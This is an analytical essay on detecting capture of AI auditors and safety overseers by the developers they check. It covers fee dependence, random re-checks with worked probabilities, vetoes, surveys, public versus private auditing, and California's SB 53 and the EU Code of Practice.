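The audit fee may be only part of what an overseer stands to gain. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services from them later. In another, private emissions-testing garages that had more to sell to car owners were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. An investigator should therefore count consulting work, free use of a company's models and possible future contracts as well as the fee.

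According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor paid equally by leading AI developers, with no other clients, would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, or eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for AI because so few companies build the most advanced models, although auditors could also take on other kinds of client.

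A more direct measure is how companies treat overseers who displease them. Raji and colleagues report that car owners were significantly less likely to return to a testing station that had given them an unfavourable result. An investigator could compare how often AI developers rehire evaluators after favourable and unfavourable reports. If developers rarely rehired the critical ones, every evaluator would know that an honest report could lose them future work, whatever the terms of their contracts. With only a handful of evaluators, though, one or two leaving for unrelated reasons could produce the same pattern.

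### Access without the company's consent

Who picks the documents an overseer receives matters more than how many there are. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis which found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An AI evaluator runs the same risk if the developer chooses which test transcripts to hand over. Access to the developer's logs would let the evaluator draw transcripts at random instead. Unannounced inspections can also help. In a study of nursing homes, they gave better information about the quality of care, though announced ones may be better at revealing organisational problems.

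Outsiders who examine a system without permission can face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. Investigators who lack a company's consent therefore need either legal protection or a public body that can compel the company to cooperate.

Even without such powers, an overseer can hold a company's refusal against it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. A company might have a good reason to refuse, such as protecting a model from theft, so they also want a fair way to settle disputes. An overseer that never asks for anything sensitive will never be refused, so an investigator should look at its requests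 as well as the company's answers.

### Decisions that cost the company something

A veto against managers' wishes is strong evidence of independence, because a captured overseer would almost never issue one. The lack of a veto is much weaker evidence of capture. Suppose that an independent overseer would block 10% of launches. If each launch is a separate decision, the chance that it blocks none of 12 is:

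P(no vetoes) = (1 − 0.10)^12 = 28%

Suppose an overseer has blocked none of 12 launches, and an observer starts with a 50% chance that it is independent. If a captured overseer never blocks anything and an independent one would block 10% of launches, the observer should lower that chance to 22%. This is a reason to look more closely, but it is far from proof that the overseer is captured. If safe launches are so common that an independent overseer would block only 2%, it would have a 78% chance of blocking none of the 12, and the chance of independence would fall only to 44%. Nobody knows which rate is right for frontier AI.

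Waiting for more launches takes too long. At a veto rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no vetoes falls below 5% only after 29 launches. A developer that submits six launches a year to its committee would need almost five years to reach that number, and by then the committee's members and the models might be completely different.

A strong overseer may also issue few vetoes, because managers who expect a refusal will fix or withdraw a model before the vote. An effective committee and a captured one could therefore both approve everything put before them, so investigators should count the proposals that managers changed, delayed or dropped after an objection. Draft proposals and messages from before the vote would show these cases better than the final minutes.

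As with published criticism, how much a decision hurt the company matters too. A company could even arrange for its overseer to block a product the company had already decided to cancel. To rule this out, an investigator could check managers' earlier plans, such as whether they had set a launch date or booked computing power.

### Re-checking a random sample

Re-checks produce far more evidence than vetoes if an overseer has approved many files. A file here means one thing that it has approved, such as a test result and the evidence behind it. Suppose that a captured overseer wrongly passes 10% of files and that a second evaluator re-checks *n* of them at random, recognising every error. Then:

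P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^*n*

If 10% of the files the overseer passed contain errors, a second evaluator that checks 29 of them at random has a 1 − 0.9^29 = 95% chance of finding at least one error. This probability is about the same whether the overseer has passed 1,000 files or 100,000. If the second evaluator recognised only half of the errors, it would need to check 59 files to reach the same probability.

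Suppose an honest overseer wrongly passes 2% of files and a captured one wrongly passes 10%. A re-check of 29 files will still find at least one error 44% of the time if the overseer is honest. An investigator who initially thought capture as likely as not should raise its probability to 68% after finding one or more errors, but lower it to 8% after finding none. Three or more errors would be much stronger evidence of a problem, because this happens in 57% of samples at the higher rate and only 2% at the lower one. Even then, the overseer might be incompetent rather than captured.

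Two honest evaluators can also disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Before accusing an overseer of capture, an investigator should find out how often independent evaluators disagree about the same AI files.

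The main obstacle in frontier AI is again the small number of decisions. If an overseer has passed ten files and one is wrong, re-checking nine at random gives a 90% chance of finding it, so the second evaluator must re-check all ten to reach 95%. Sampling individual claims or transcripts instead of whole launches gives a larger sample. But 29 transcripts from one badly designed test may all contain the same mistake, so checking all of them would reveal little more than checking one.

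An investigator could create more decisions to examine by planting faults in the files and seeing whether the overseer reports them. If the company knows a fault is planted, however, it has no reason to press the overseer to ignore it, so the exercise tests only competence. Only a regulator with deep access to the company's systems could plant faults without the company's knowledge.

### The direction of errors

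An incompetent overseer should make some mistakes that hurt the company, while a captured one should mostly make mistakes that help it. To find both kinds, the second evaluator must re-check files the overseer rejected as well as those it passed. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, all five mistakes in a set of five would help it about 3% of the time (0.5^5).

Even honest mistakes in AI safety may favour the company more often than not. An evaluator can easily miss a dangerous ability by not finding the right way to bring it out, and is less likely to see an ability that isn't there. If 80% of honest mistakes favour the company for this reason, five in a row will do so 33% of the time, and it would take 14 in a row to bring the chance below 5%. A better test is to compare the overseer with an evaluator who examines the same files and has nothing to gain from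 the company. If the overseer's mistakes favour the company much more often than that evaluator's do, the difficulty of the work can't explain the difference.

Auditors may also distort results for reasons other than pleasing the client. In Gujarat, some reported clean plants as dirtier than they were, probably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one. Investigators should therefore give more weight to mistakes that decided whether a company could go ahead than to small errors that did not affect that decision.

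### Employees' trust and the public's

If employees trust an overseer much less than the public does, they may have seen something the public has not. An independent team could ask both groups the same question, such as whether the overseer would stop a launch that managers wanted, and offer "don't know" as an answer. The team should also ask employees about specific events, because Boeing's delegated staff were mostly confident in their complaints process even though many had felt pressure.

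An AI company may have too few safety staff for a survey of them to give a precise result. Suppose that 20 people on a team of 30 respond and eight of them doubt the overseer. The true share of doubters could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on the views of the ten who did not respond.

A gap in the other direction, where employees trust the overseer more than the public does, is harder to interpret. Employees may know that the overseer works well, or they may own shares in the company and prefer not to doubt the overseer. If there is no gap, the overseer could have misled both groups. A survey is therefore most useful for deciding what to investigate next, such as which files to re-check.

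### Public or private auditors

Somebody independent has to run these tests. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They think governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would prevent any single institution from holding too much power over AI. A separate body would audit the auditors, repeat some of their work and revoke the credentials of those who did it badly. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. They would make it harder to capture by drawing many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries and letting several governments appoint and remove them.

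Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels for audits, based on how much deception an audit could detect. At the lowest level, auditors mostly take the company's word and would miss deliberate concealment. They estimate that such an audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and can detect cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The scheme requires someone other than the audited company to pay only from the third level up, and Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult to achieve today. They separately urged progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, but under their scheme an auditor could meet the standard they want soonest while still depending on its client for payment.

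Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, give governments a larger role. They compared nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the dangers to others were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit a company's management and security and test models from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

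Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine systems worked. They describe public bodies as heavily involved in every stage of aviation auditing, yet Boeing ended up responsible for most certification tasks on the 737 MAX. A public body can have full legal authority and still hand most of the work to the company it oversees. It can also come under political pressure, and Biddle and colleagues warn that regulation is difficult where politicians depend on technology firms for campaign money.

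Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different from a company's audit of itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. They would also open auditing to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, and collect complaints in a national database to help decide what to audit. Companies' secrets need not prevent outside audits. The US standards agency, for example, tests facial recognition systems through a special interface, so companies don't have to hand over their models.

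All three proposals combine outside auditors with public oversight, and they differ mainly over who should handle the most sensitive tests. For detecting capture, it may matter more that the auditor and the body re-checking its work depend on different people for money and appointments. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that re-checking helps. Auditors whose work the accounting board could inspect did better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, because the auditors it could not inspect mostly worked for foreign companies.

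### What current law allows

California's SB 53 allows few of these tests. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires no audit and gives no official the power to inspect a model. A large developer must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but it could comply by reporting that none were.

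The law makes a company's own procedures partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company whose framework gives its committee a veto could be penalized for ignoring it, though it could avoid that risk by promising less. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and companies that redact published documents must keep the originals for five years, which would help an investigator compare the two versions. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

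SB 53 can help officials learn some of what insiders know. Its new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, while other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information each year about their reports to the state. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more confidence in reporting, so the totals will be a poor measure of trust.

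The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to a test of independence. It defines an independent external evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It does not specify whether an ordinary audit fee creates dependence. Developers choose their own evaluators but must explain the choice to the EU's AI Office. They do not need an external evaluator if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days.

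The code also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that it can re-check a few results. If 10% of the underlying results were wrong, five samples would include an error only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 29 samples would raise the chance to 95% if the developer drew them at random. The AI Office also receives the developer's full safety report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report must explain how the developer decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy company.

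Developers don't have to follow the Code of Practice, because they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those powers could support re-checks without a developer's consent. But they are aimed at developers and their models, so the Commission would have to infer an evaluator's capture from the faults the evaluator had missed.

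### Whether companies can game the tests

Once a test is published, companies know what they must appear to do. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that people who must meet a target will aim at it instead of the outcome it was supposed to measure. A company could route its auditor's fee through a foundation it controls, arrange for its overseer to veto something unimportant, and coach its staff before a survey. It could then advertise that its overseer had passed every test for capture. Raji and colleagues describe a similar case involving the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed complete accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union while facing lawsuits over how it had collected images of people's faces.

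Random re-checks are the hardest test to game, because a company can know the rule without knowing which files it must clean up. A captured overseer that wrongly passes 10% of files would have to cut that share to about 2.4% to have even a 50% chance that 29 random re-checks find no error, and it would then be doing most of what the public wanted from it. The evaluator should draw the sample only after the overseer has finished its work, because a company that knew which files would be chosen could correct those 29 and leave the rest. Companies should also be prevented from keeping the test questions and training their models on them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

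Decisions that are costly to the company are also fairly hard to fake. If a company lets its overseer block a profitable launch in order to look honest, the public is still protected. But the cost can be hard to judge, so evidence of managers' earlier plans matters. An overseer could more easily manipulate the direction of its errors, by adding a few trivial mistakes that hurt the company to balance the serious ones that help it.

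Rules on appointment and pay are the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company makes capture harder if it truly gives up the power to dismiss its overseer, but not if it moves that power to a friendly trust. Fear and coaching may distort survey answers. But deception is riskier when many employees know about it, and Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who expose it. If 20 people know and each has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. This assumes that they decide separately, which is doubtful where everyone fears the same managers.

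A company could also try to capture the second evaluator. If the overseer and the second evaluator each had a 20% chance of being captured, and these chances were unrelated, both would be captured only 4% of the time. In frontier AI the chances are probably related, because both would come from the same small pool of experts and might hope to work for the same few companies.
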